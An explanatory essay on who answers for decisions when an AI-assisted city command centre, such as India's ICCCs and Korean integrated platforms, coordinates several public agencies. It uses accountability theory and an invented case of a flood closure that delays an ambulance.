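# Accountability when one AI system coordinates many public agencies

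## What a city command centre does and how much it decides

A city command centre is a control room where staff monitor data from many public services at once, including emergency calls, traffic cameras, flood sensors and GPS trackers on refuse lorries. The centre runs on a coordinating platform, which is software that pools data from several agencies and shows, recommends, assigns or carries out responses. India has built such rooms in 100 cities and calls each one an Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC). Many of the platforms now include AI, mostly models that recognise events in video. When a flooded road stays open or an ambulance arrives late, several bodies have usually contributed, and it can be hard to establish which of them is accountable. Much depends on how much of the decision the platform made. In most documented centres, the platform decides less than the word "command"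 suggests.

### Why the agencies are separate

No single official runs all of a city's services. In India, the Bureau of Indian Standards lists roads, water supply, sewerage, sanitation, street lighting and solid waste as municipal work, but the police answer to the state government. In Brazil, the main police forces and the fire brigade answer to the state governor, not the mayor. Korea's police are a national force, while local governments run most of the camera control rooms.

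There are decent reasons for this division. Police officers can detain people, and few legislatures want to give that power to the agency that collects refuse. A water utility is funded by its tariffs and has to account for them. Each line department (an agency with its own legal duties, budget and chain of command) also has a head who can be questioned about its work, so responsibility for routine service is fairly easy to trace.

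Agencies that work separately cope badly with events that involve several of them. If an underpass floods, a municipal crew has to run the pumps, the police have to close the road, the fire brigade may have to rescue drivers and the electricity company may have to cut the supply. Each may hear about the flood from a different caller. The *ICCC Maturity Assessment Framework (IMAF)*, a self-assessment guide that India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs (MoHUA) issued in January 2021, lists the "siloed functioning of different departments" among the problems technology should solve. *Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC) for Mumbai Suburban* (Amondkar and Kulkarni, 2026) adds that state or national control of urban management in India often led to duplicated roles.

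A government could merge the agencies, which means new statutes and a long fight, or it could keep them separate and connect their data, as the platform does. The platform is attractive because departments keep their powers and budgets, but this also means that its owner can see into the departments without having authority over them. Guidance for city officials from the Smart Cities Mission (2021), the national programme that funded the Indian centres, calls the platform a "decision support system" and lists cities' limited capacity to bring line departments on board among the usual implementation problems.

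Rio de Janeiro opened its municipal operations centre at the end of 2010, after deadly floods and landslides that April. India launched its Smart Cities Mission in 2015 (UN-Habitat, 2023), and the first Indian centre followed in 2017. There were 53 by January 2021, and all 100 cities in the mission had one by October 2023, according to MoHUA's *ICCC Maturity Assessment Framework (IMAF) 2.0* (2023). Korea began spreading a standard integrated platform among its local governments in 2015. By September 2024, 233 of them used it, and Korea had also introduced it in cities in Türkiye, Thailand and Bangladesh, according to *Korea's Smart City Solutions*, a catalogue on the Korean government's smart-city website.

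### The path of one alert

In India the buyer is normally a special-purpose company, a government-owned company that each city set up for its smart-city projects. It plans, approves, pays for and manages those projects (World Economic Forum, 2023). It also hires a system integrator, the contractor that builds the platform and connects other agencies' systems to it. The Smart Cities Mission's template tender, *Model RFP 2.0*, and an actual tender, Hubballi Dharwad Smart City Limited's *RFP for Selection of Local System Integrator* (2018), both follow this arrangement.

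MoHUA divides the platform into four "engines". One collects data, one analyses and correlates it, one holds the rules for responding and one handles communication with people and devices. Its 2021 guide uses a monsoon flood as an example. For a camera above an underpass, the steps run roughly as follows, though ownership differs from city to city.

1. Sensor. The camera films water rising on the road. It may belong to the city or to the police, and MoHUA also encourages cities to take feeds from schools, shops and housing societies. In Tirupati, according to Construction World's *ICCC Goes Live in Tirupati With Data Driven Monitoring*, the network of about 400 cameras at 135 locations includes sites under the police and sites under the municipal corporation. Whoever owns the camera can end the process here by switching it off or leaving it broken. A city earns full marks from the ministry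 once more than 90% of its installed devices work, so some dead cameras are normal.

2. Data link. The video travels to the centre over a network that the special-purpose company typically pays for and the integrator maintains. If the camera feeds a department's own system, that department has to open the system to the platform, and it can refuse or delay. The quality of the link varies a good deal: the ministry's 2023 form lets a city record either an automatic connection or a spreadsheet passed along by hand.

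3. Analysis. Software checks the picture for standing water and may compare it with a water-level sensor and the rain forecast. The integrator usually supplies and adjusts this software. If its staff set the alarm threshold too high, no alert appears, and the departments downstream have no way of noticing.

4. Matching to an operating procedure. The rules engine looks up the written instruction for a flooded road. MoHUA expects such a procedure to name the person responsible, the action, the prerequisites and the equipment. The special-purpose company's board approves the manual that contains it, and the departments are supposed to join in reviewing it. A department that objects at that stage can keep a duty out of the text. Where no procedure exists, the alert reaches the control room without an instruction.

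5. Operator's screen. An operator sees the alert, the live picture and the location. The room belongs to the company, but the integrator supplies staff under its contract. The operator can confirm the alert, dismiss it as false or miss it.

6. Message to an agency. The platform or the operator contacts the person whom the procedure names, or the operator simply turns to a department's representative in the same room. The ministry wants those representatives there and gives full marks only if more than 90% of the relevant departments work from the premises. The recipient can act, ask for confirmation, pass the message up the department's own hierarchy or ignore it.

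7. Action in the field. Police officers close the road and a municipal crew starts the pump. The vehicles and the pump belong to their departments, and so does the power to send them somewhere else. The operator is not their superior.

8. Closing record. Somebody marks the job as finished and the platform stores the time. The company keeps the log, commonly on systems that the integrator runs. A department can hold the case open by not reporting back, or close it early. The log then shows a report of completion, which is not the same thing as a dry road unless someone looks at the camera again.

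Software decides whether the picture counts as a flood and which procedure applies. People in at least three organisations make the other decisions along this path.

### Four levels of authority

Other platforms do more than this, or less. Four levels cover the range.

| Authority level | What the platform does | Ordinary example | If nobody in the control room responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | Puts information in front of a person | Fire dispatchers see live video and the location of an incident | Nothing happens |
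| Advise | Proposes a response | A flood simulation gives officials evacuation routes | Nothing happens |
| Assign | Sends a task to an agency or worker | A waste-collection request goes to a particular officer and vehicle | The task still arrives |
| Act | Operates equipment | Street lights switch on as the sun sets | The equipment still operates |

The video and flood examples come from *Korea's Smart City Solutions*. The waste and lighting examples come from MoHUA's 2021 guide, which offers them as uses a city could adopt. The last column is a practical test for doubtful cases. If an operator must press a button before the waste officer receives the request, the platform has advised and the operator has assigned it.

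The level matters because accountability means explaining one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and that body needs to know whose conduct to examine. When a platform only shows a flood, the obvious people to question are those who saw it or should have been watching. When it advises, the official who took or rejected the advice still made the decision, but the supplier may also have to explain a bad simulation. When it assigns tasks, the dispute is over whether the department received the task and had a duty to obey. When equipment acts directly, no official made a choice at that moment, so the inquiry has to go back to whoever wrote the rule, maintained the device and agreed that no person need approve each action. These are sensible places for an inquiry to begin, but the law may distribute blame differently.

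The 2023 framework from India's ministry, MoHUA, has its own three-level scale, which is easy to confuse with this one. Level 1 is "situational awareness", such as watching for waterlogging. Level 2 is carrying out operating procedures and coordinating departments, for example over road digging. Level 3 is using data analysis to support decisions, such as a study of where road accidents happen. The scale measures how a city uses its data, so a high rating is no evidence that a platform commands anyone. A Level 3 accident study obliges nobody to act, while a Level 2 alert may give a department a deadline.

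How much a centre decides varies by function. The same room may show video to the police, assign work to waste crews and switch street lights automatically, so it makes sense to classify each function separately.

### Rules, detection models and agents

Much of what is loosely called AI in these platforms consists of fixed rules. For example, if water rises above a set threshold, the platform raises an alert and opens a specified procedure. A person wrote the rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same water level always gives the same result. If the threshold was wrong, an investigator can find out who chose it.

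In machine-learning detection, developers instead train a model on many example images so that it can estimate how likely a new picture is to contain something such as smoke or a person on the ground. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which the estimate triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of real events missed but can overwhelm operators with false alarms. An investigator can't trace a particular miss to a single line in the model, so they have to test the model on many cases and ask who accepted its error rate.

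Korea's "selective monitoring" systems are of this kind. *Korea's Smart City Solutions* lists loitering, intrusion, fights, collapses, fire and abandoned objects among the events they detect. Operators then concentrate on the footage in which the software has found something. In the city of Osan, one operator used to watch 500 cameras, and since 2022 four have managed 2,200, or 550 each. That looks like a small saving in labour, though the catalogue calls it a significant improvement. The change in what operators see is probably more important. Formally, the system only displays footage, but it also selects what operators concentrate on, so no human may ever see an event it misses.

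A language-model agent is a program built around the kind of model that powers chatbots. It takes a goal in ordinary language, plans steps towards it and uses other software to carry them out, such as by searching a database or sending a message, without anyone having to write the steps in advance. An agent told to keep an underpass safe might alert the bus company even though no procedure mentions buses. That could be useful, but an investigator would need a full record of what the agent read and did, because the written procedure would no longer explain the outcome. The functions that MoHUA and the Korean catalogue describe run on rules, detection models and simulations. An agent that assigned work to several agencies would be a real change for these centres, so evidence about the existing ones should not be read as evidence about such an agent.

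### What runs in 2025 and 2026

India's Smart Cities Mission ended on 31 March 2025. Chatterjee (2025), in *Smart cities' command rooms face uncertainty*, reported that a centre costs 2–3 crore rupees (20–30 million) a year to run and that the centres' future was in doubt. Praharaj (2025), in *Command and control governance in the 100 smart cities mission in India*, analysed investment and implementation across all 100 cities and found that the platforms' design and use varied significantly between them. Any general claim about how much authority Indian command centres have is therefore suspect. The safest reading is that centres commonly show information, while whether they also advise or assign depends on the city and the service. The evidence that they act directly is weaker. The ministry's 2021 questionnaire covers whether a platform can control devices and restart sensors, but this does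 not establish that anyone uses those functions.

Several of the newer Indian projects belong to the police alone. One opened in Navi Mumbai in August 2026 (Mid-Day, *Prahari CCTV Command Centre*, 2026). In Telangana, four police commissionerates had 2,306 working cameras in total, with 862 more on the way (Srinivas, *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance*, 2026). Hyderabad's police also plan mobile command vehicles with software that will count crowds, identify offenders by face recognition and report to the crime control unit (Farooq, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*, 2026). This software would operate at the show level, with a detection model selecting what to show. It would also stay inside one chain of command, which removes much of the difficulty over who answers to whom.

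In Korea the integrated platform mainly displays information. It sends the location, details and live video of an incident to the police and fire services, which still control their own dispatch. Busan and a district of Ulsan have flood and disaster simulations that provide advice. Seoul planned to convert about 160,000 cameras to AI analysis by 2026. These details come from a catalogue that promotes Korean technology and names its suppliers, so they are better evidence that the systems exist than that they work well. Dubai's police have gone a little further within their own force, using AI maps to guide patrols to emergencies (Ali, *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*).

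*What is an Integrated Command and Control Center (ICCC)?*, a sales page from the vendor VMukti, promises that operators can "detect, decide, and dispatch from one console", with automated escalation. The government page for a working centre, Prayagraj Division's *Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC)*, describes the more limited role of collating information and "helping in the analysis of data for quicker decision making". A console may well be able to send a dispatch message to a police car, but the police decide whether the car has to go.

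## What it means to answer for a coordinated decision

When an ambulance comes late, people ask who is accountable, but they can mean different things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, so that an outsider can check whether it exists. It is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

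The accountability relation usually has three stages: informing, debating and judging. Suppose a city's fire brigade misses its response-time targets for a month. Its chief informs the council of the figures and explains them. Councillors debate the explanation, perhaps asking why two engines were out of service. Then they judge, which could mean accepting the account, condemning it or calling for a resignation. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition, but these can be informal, and someone other than the forum (here, the council) can impose them. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman obtains redress without any formal power to punish.

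This definition separates accountability from transparency, causal responsibility, blame and legal liability, which people confuse with it. A city that publishes every command-centre alert online is transparent, but publishing the alerts does not oblige anyone to answer questions about them. Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to an outcome, so a corroded pump can be causally responsible for a flood even though a pump cannot explain anything. Blame is a verdict that somebody did wrong, whereas a forum can hear an explanation and find no fault. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty, and a city's insurer may settle a claim without any official explaining what happened.

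Besides courts, Bovens lists four kinds of forum: political ones such as councils and voters, administrative ones such as auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and social groups such as clients' associations, though he doubts that social groups can always judge and sanction. Each forum applies its own standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. With a command centre, an auditor may ask what the cameras cost while a police tribunal asks whether an officer followed orders. Both can be satisfied without anyone having explained why the agencies failed to act together.

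### Many hands

A forum often can't tell whom to question. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold everyone responsible, and Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility.

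Bovens describes four strategies that a forum can try, and a coordinating platform makes trouble for most of them:

- Corporate accountability treats the organisation as the actor, which saves the forum from sorting out individuals. But several organisations share a platform, and the special-purpose company that owns it doesn't employ the police.
- Hierarchical accountability starts with the highest official, who then questions subordinates. The municipal and police hierarchies may meet only in the state or national government, a long way above the control room.
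- Collective accountability lets a forum hold any member answerable for the whole. Bovens thinks this suits small bodies such as cabinets and is otherwise hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt.
- Individual accountability judges people by what each of them contributed. It is the fairest strategy, but somebody has to reconstruct the contributions. A platform can actually help here, since it records times and messages that would once have gone unrecorded.

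Thompson returns to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) and is more hopeful about holding individuals responsible. On the usual criteria, people are responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance does not always excuse an official, because some mistakes are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them. Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. Even if investigators cannot name anyone who caused a massive oil spill, they may well be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions while drilling the well.

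Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", without saying who should have shared or pooled it. He objects on practical grounds that nobody can redesign an office without knowing what the person in it did or failed to do. Failures of coordination are easy to describe in this way, so his warning applies directly to command centres.

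A platform involves more people in a decision and separates them in time and place. If different bodies own the sensor, the rule and the barrier, each can truthfully say that it did not decide to close the road. The person who wrote the rule may have left years ago. Bovens describes this kind of conduct as the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Answering for a decision is even harder when agencies rely on each other's data. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how Dutch agencies pay child benefit. A municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank uses that record to prepare a claim, and another agency uses the bank's decision to start work on a means-tested supplement. In 2014 a computer made 77% of the bank's decisions. Agencies in such chains mostly don't check the substance of what they receive, and they may reuse data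 whose definitions only roughly match what they need. An error at the town hall can therefore become a wrong payment two agencies later, and past decisions are difficult to correct in these systems. Parents at least have time to object to a wrong payment, unlike drivers approaching a flooded underpass.

Responsibility for the software is also divided among many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), drawing on work by Helen Nissenbaum, points out that no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, and that separate groups of engineers build modules which often depend on other firms' code. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that each firm may then take responsibility only for the component it controls. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds the same division in recruitment,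 among data vendors, model developers, platform providers and employers. The camera firm, the model developer and the system integrator can each pass their own tests, and the assembled platform can still fail.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers the organisation that uses such a product and is supposed to manage its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know about a risk, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they created it. The paper proposes leaving primary responsibility with the user but also holding suppliers responsible, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This seems right, though it assumes that somebody can find out what each supplier knew. The law and the contracts may assign responsibility differently.

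### The closed road and the late ambulance

An invented case helps show who could answer for what. At 17:40 a sensor in an underpass measures 25 centimetres of water. The limit in the operating procedure is 20, so the platform lowers the barriers without waiting for human approval. It is acting at the highest authority level, direct control of equipment, and following a fixed rule. The road stays shut for 50 minutes. Eight cars a minute normally use it at that hour, so the closure keeps 400 cars out of the water.

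At 17:44 an ambulance sets out for a patient on the far side. The direct route takes nine minutes, and the ambulance sits high enough to get through. Nobody has told the crew about the barrier. They reach it after two minutes, spend two more driving back, and then follow another route that takes 11. They arrive at 17:59 instead of 17:53.

Earlier decisions help explain why the crew did not know about the closure. A year earlier, the regional health department refused to give the command centre live ambulance locations, citing patient privacy. The operating procedure requires the traffic police to inform other emergency services of a closure but sets no deadline. The police received the platform's message at 17:41 and passed it to ambulance control at 17:47.

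Thompson's advice to describe the harm narrowly helps here. If the crew had known about the closure when they left, they would have taken the 11-minute route and arrived two minutes late. Closing the road therefore delayed them by two minutes, and failing to warn them delayed them by another four.

How far each person or body can answer for a coordinated decision depends on whether they had the authority to act differently, whether they knew or should have known the relevant facts, whether there is a record of what they did, and whether some forum has the power to make them explain it.

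| Who | Authority | Knowledge | Record | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner (regional health department) | Controls ambulance locations | Knew the centre couldn't see ambulances | Letter refusing the data link | Regional assembly, health inspectors |
| Author of the rule (engineer at the special-purpose company) | Drafted the rule, which the board approved | Could foresee ambulances on this road | Dated manual, board minutes | Company board, auditors |
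| Operator (employee of the integrator) | Could raise the barrier by hand | Saw the flood but no ambulance | Log of every click | Employer |
| Receiving agency (traffic police) | Could warn ambulance control | Knew of the closure from 17:41 | Times of receipt and forwarding | Police command, state government, courts |
| System integrator | Could change only what its contract covered | Knew from testing that the ambulance map was empty | Test report on its own servers | The company, under the contract |
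| Mayor | Controls the city's budget, but neither police nor ambulances | Knew that some agencies had not joined | Budget approval | Council, voters |

The police have the most to explain. They had the authority and the information, they waited six minutes, according to the log, and several forums can question them. A warning within three minutes would have saved four of the six minutes. They may still have a reasonable explanation, because the procedure gave them no deadline and the officer on duty may have been sending patrols to the flood. If so, the engineer who wrote the procedure and the board that approved it would have to answer for much of the delay.

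Responsibility for the other two minutes is harder to assign. To save them, someone had to raise the barrier as the ambulance approached, which required the health department to share the ambulance's location and the operator to notice it. The department can say that the operator might have missed the ambulance anyway, and the operator can say that the map showed nothing. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats cases of this form mathematically. It uses a counterfactual test under which, roughly, people are responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Neither the department nor the operator meets this condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though the decision rule contains no AI. A direct telephone line from the operator to ambulance control would remove the gap, because the operator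 could then locate the ambulance without the department's data.

That test is stricter than most people running an inquiry would want. The health department knew what it was refusing and can explain why privacy mattered more, so it can be accountable even if its refusal alone did not settle the outcome. But it answers to a regional assembly whose members may never hear about a barrier in one city. Withholding (refusing or delaying data that the platform needs) can therefore lead to harm that the people a department answers to do not see.

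Whoever wrote the rule should answer a different question from the police. The 20-centimetre limit applies to every flood, so it is fairer to weigh its harms and benefits over many closures. If one in a hundred of the 400 cars would have stalled, this closure prevented four breakdowns rather than 400. A forum that considers only the complaint before it will tend to judge the rule too harshly, because it can identify the patient but not the four drivers who avoided a breakdown.

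The operator could have raised the barrier but had no reason to, so they have little to answer for beyond whether they read the screen properly. The integrator should explain why it delivered a map that didn't show ambulances and whether it warned anyone. It owes that explanation to the company that hired it, and the patient's family may have no right to hear it. Thompson notes that leaders who "take responsibility" for a failure typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for who was responsible. The mayor should instead explain why the city allowed automatic barriers before the ambulance service had joined the platform.

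The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" tends to cover. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of it. Most of the ambulance case is fragmented: the police delayed the warning, the engineer omitted a deadline, and the department withheld the locations. None of them clearly has to explain how these actions combined.

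Thompson's remedy for that is to appoint someone to look after it, which he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from defects in the structure, and the government then names particular people to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, the forum knows whom to call. For the underpass, the government might require an official to list missing data links every quarter and recommend switching automatic barriers to manual where a link matters. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands requires more people. It also requires a government with authority over all the agencies, since a city official can't give orders to a regional health department.

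### Whether automation leaves a gap

Some philosophers think automation creates a deeper problem than scattered paperwork. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued from five premises that there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible for what learning machines do.

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.
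2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves otherwise.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates. The manufacturer can't predict its behaviour in a particular case, and nobody can read from a neural network what it has learnt.
4. Operators often can't supervise it either, because it has better information than they have or works too fast for them.
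5. Society will not give these machines up. Matthias names traffic control among the tasks too complicated for simple, checkable programs.

If all five hold, there are some harmful actions for which nobody is responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, and no operator chose it.

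The flooded road does not fit the argument, because the third premise is false here. Matthias says that people can inspect and correct programs built from explicit rules, and the 20-centimetre limit is such a rule. The city would create his responsibility gap only if it replaced the rule with a model that adjusts diversions every day based on the previous day's traffic. Suppose the model learns to send cars down the street that ambulances use. No engineer wrote that instruction, and the operator has no time to check each diversion.

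Even then, many writers deny that there is a gap. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) assigns the design and performance of a medical AI to its designer and the decision to act on its output to the doctor. An unforeseeable error is then bad luck, like an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug, and leaves no mystery about responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues similarly that an AI system can't bear any responsibility, so people can't hand part of theirs to it. It holds designers responsible for the architecture, those who deploy the system for the setting and performance targets, and operators for checking the results. In the case of the learning diversions, people bought the model, chose traffic flow as its goal, and let it learn on public roads without protecting ambulance routes.

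Matthias and his critics are partly asking about different choices. He asks whether anyone controlled the particular diversion, while they ask whether anyone controlled the decision to use a machine whose diversions nobody could predict. Matthias anticipated this reply and accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but he called that a different point. He also rejected the appeal to statistics, since knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't happen.

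This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find someone guilty of the particular error, but it has much less force against accountability in Bovens's sense. An official who accepted a known error rate can explain why it was acceptable, and a council can judge the explanation, even if no one foresaw the particular failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) allow for this by dividing the responsibility gap into four, separating culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the wider debate as between "fatalists", who think the gap irresolvable, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. The deflationists have the better argument on public accountability, provided the institutions can call the people who made the choices to account.

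An agency can meet the formal requirements of accountability without anyone giving a useful answer. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a public employee who ranks job applicants with software. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post but give her little time and poor training, so she doesn't know that it is unreliable for the post she is filling. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, she gives honest but bad ones. Her managers and the developer could give better reasons, but the applicant may have no right to question them.

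Their argument covers simple software as well as opaque models, so it applies to the barrier rule. They also analysed 16 guidelines on public-sector AI and found that some call for processes that amount to auditing, but that the debate is unclear about what auditors are entitled to see. For coordinating platforms, this gap is probably more pressing than the one Matthias described, because the people who made the important choices exist but are hard to bring before a forum.

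### Where blame falls and discretion moves

If a forum can't reach those people, it may hold someone easier to reach accountable instead. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

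Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. Elish sees a similar mismatch between control and blame in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which went down in the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

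These are case histories, and she uses press coverage as evidence of where blame went. They show that the pattern occurs but not how often, and courts may treat operators differently than newspapers do. The mechanism is still plausible in a command centre. In the ambulance case, the operator has the most detailed record and very little freedom. An investigator who starts with the log will see that the operator watched the barrier come down and did nothing, and will have to go to other offices for the refusal letter and the integrator's test report. Placing a human in the control room therefore does not guarantee meaningful accountability. Experiments can test whether operators in fact overrule automated advice.

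Much of the freedom that operators lack has gone to the people who write the rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this shift in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew their applicants, and one head of department refused money to a student who had arrived by car. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a 1986 law, the computer decided without them unless the student objected. Traffic fines changed similarly in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new system did not allow this.

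Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, moved to the system designers and legal staff, who had to decide what a vague term in the statute meant before a computer could apply it. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-grant system, which shows that the designers' choice had legal effect and that a court could correct it. The court could do so because a single agency had issued a decision that a student could appeal, but a driver who meets a barrier gets no such decision.

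The Dutch findings carry over only in part. Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether policing would change in the same way. They also expected less pressure to automate where officials work in numerous independent agencies, the arrangement a command centre is meant to coordinate. It is reasonable to expect a strong shift towards designers in simple functions such as barriers and street lights, and a weak one in decisions about where to send police officers.

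In their later study, Zouridis and colleagues found that developers had gained further discretion by choosing which agencies' systems to connect and which data to use. Formally nothing had changed, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new link. They also cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar suggesting that front-line officials keep some discretion, which the computer system conceals. An investigator who relies on a tidy log may therefore miss a choice that an officer made, or assume the officer had a choice when there was none.

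Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion among levels of government, so that front-line workers may spend more time on difficult cases while managers gain better ways to check their work. This improves on the simple idea that computers take decisions away from people, because a police commander with a new dashboard may gain power over officers even if the software never gives an order. Goldsmith and Yang also consider accountability to superiors, fellow professionals and citizens separately.

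Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that the support for their argument is mainly conceptual. They illustrate it with other researchers' cases, including Swedish welfare offices, a Spanish tool that flags irregular public contracts, and Brazilian environmental police whose commanders follow officers' work through digital dashboards. In those cases, people kept the final decision or used the software to supervise others. To support their suggestion that AI could increase discretion and accountability together, they offer a diagram of their own but no measurements. They list fragmented responsibility among the risks, but their cases concern staff inside particular services and so offer little evidence about what happens when a platform sends one agency's task to another.

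## What laws, contracts and operating rules assign

An agency must carry out a task that appears on its screen only if a law, contract or order requires it to. Statutes, contracts and operating procedures therefore set out who has a duty to act and who may give instructions, but they are weak evidence of what people did. For example, a procedure can give the traffic police three minutes to pass on a flood warning, but only a log or a witness can establish whether they did.

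### Command before AI

Emergency services had to combine agencies with separate chiefs long before anyone tried to do it with software. Californian fire agencies and their partners developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after the 1970 wildfires showed how badly they worked together. It is now the standard American way of running an emergency, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Incident Management System* (2017) sets it out. The federal government makes adoption a condition of its preparedness grants.

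Under single command, one incident commander sets the objectives, approves the plan and is accountable for how the incident is managed. This suits incidents that are clearly one agency's responsibility, such as a warehouse fire for the fire brigade. The commander's authority comes from the head of the agency, often through a written delegation that can include priorities, spending limits and decisions the commander must refer back to the agency.

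Agencies use unified command when several of them have legal responsibility for an incident. Each sends a commander, and the commanders agree on one set of objectives and one action plan, which a single operations chief carries out. At a flooded underpass, the police, the fire brigade and the municipal engineers might agree to get people out of the water first and then keep a route open for ambulances, with a fire officer running operations. The agencies share the choice of objectives and the direction of the crews they commit, but each keeps its legal powers and its accountability for its own staff and equipment. The fire officer can send a police team to a junction, but doesn't gain the power to arrest anyone or discipline a constable. No commander has a casting vote, so disputes they can't settle go to the officials who appointed them.

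This only works if the representatives have the authority to commit their agencies. MoHUA gives cities marks for having departments' representatives in the command centre, but a representative who must call a superior before promising a pump crew lacks that authority. The American system also normally separates command from the control room. An emergency operations centre gathers information and finds resources, while incident commanders direct the work at the scene. Despite its name, a city command centre is more like an emergency operations centre.

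Software could assign tasks within unified command, provided the commanders had agreed on its plan. Each task would then trace to objectives that both a police and a fire commander had approved. But the commanders take time to assemble, and the arrangement ends with the incident. It is little use in the first two minutes of a flood or for daily refuse collection, so the agencies need a standing agreement for those.

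### India's company and the departments around it

India's standing arrangement uses a special-purpose company, a limited company under the Companies Act 2013 in which the state government and the municipality hold equal shares. Private investors may join only if those two shares stay equal and together form a majority, so the mission's rules allow a 40:40:20 split but not 35:45:20.

The board includes nominees of the central government, the state and the municipality, and independent directors. A seat for another public body, such as a water board, is optional. The state chooses the chair from a short list of senior officials, including the district collector, who heads the district administration, and the municipal commissioner, who runs the municipality's staff. The chief executive has a fixed three-year term, and early removal requires the national ministry's approval. This protects the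 chief executive from local politics, but they have authority to supervise only the company's own employees.

The company gets its public powers by delegation. The mission encourages each state to delegate the municipal council's rights and obligations for the smart-city project to the company, as far as municipal law allows. The company can't receive powers the municipality never had, and municipal powers vary widely between cities. According to the World Economic Forum, Mumbai's municipality provides a range of services comparable to other global metropolises, Bengaluru's has more limited powers, and some smaller cities do little more than manage solid waste. The police answer to the state government in most of India and to the central government in Delhi, so a municipality has no power over them to delegate.

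Two other bodies are supposed to bring the departments together. The chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, chairs the state steering committee, which includes the heads of the relevant line departments. Its listed tasks are to give guidance, exchange ideas and review proposals. The inter-departmental task force was a condition of entering the national competition for funds. Its prescribed members are the municipality, urban development authorities and other public bodies, but the police are not named.

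| Body | Formal role | Power over the police | Power over water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board and chief executive | Approve, buy and run projects | None | Only where the municipality runs water and has delegated the power |
| State steering committee | Guides and reviews | None of its own | None of its own |
| Inter-departmental task force | Coordinates | None | None |
| System integrator | Builds and maintains the platform | None | None |
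| State government | Runs state departments | Yes, through the police hierarchy | Yes over its own department; over a separate board, as its statute allows |
| District disaster authority | Prepares for and responds to disasters | Yes, for disaster measures | Yes, for disaster measures |

The chief secretary can still put pressure on a department, but through the ordinary state hierarchy rather than a committee vote. The last row of the table shows the clearest power of compulsion. Under section 33 of the Disaster Management Act 2005, the district authority may order any department at district level, or any local authority, to take measures against a disaster, and the recipient must comply. The collector chairs that authority. A collector who also chairs the company can both buy the platform and issue a binding flood order, but only the role in the district authority makes the order binding.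 An alert from the platform is not binding until the collector adopts it. A routinely waterlogged underpass may not count as a disaster anyway, because the Act defines one as something beyond the affected community's capacity to cope.

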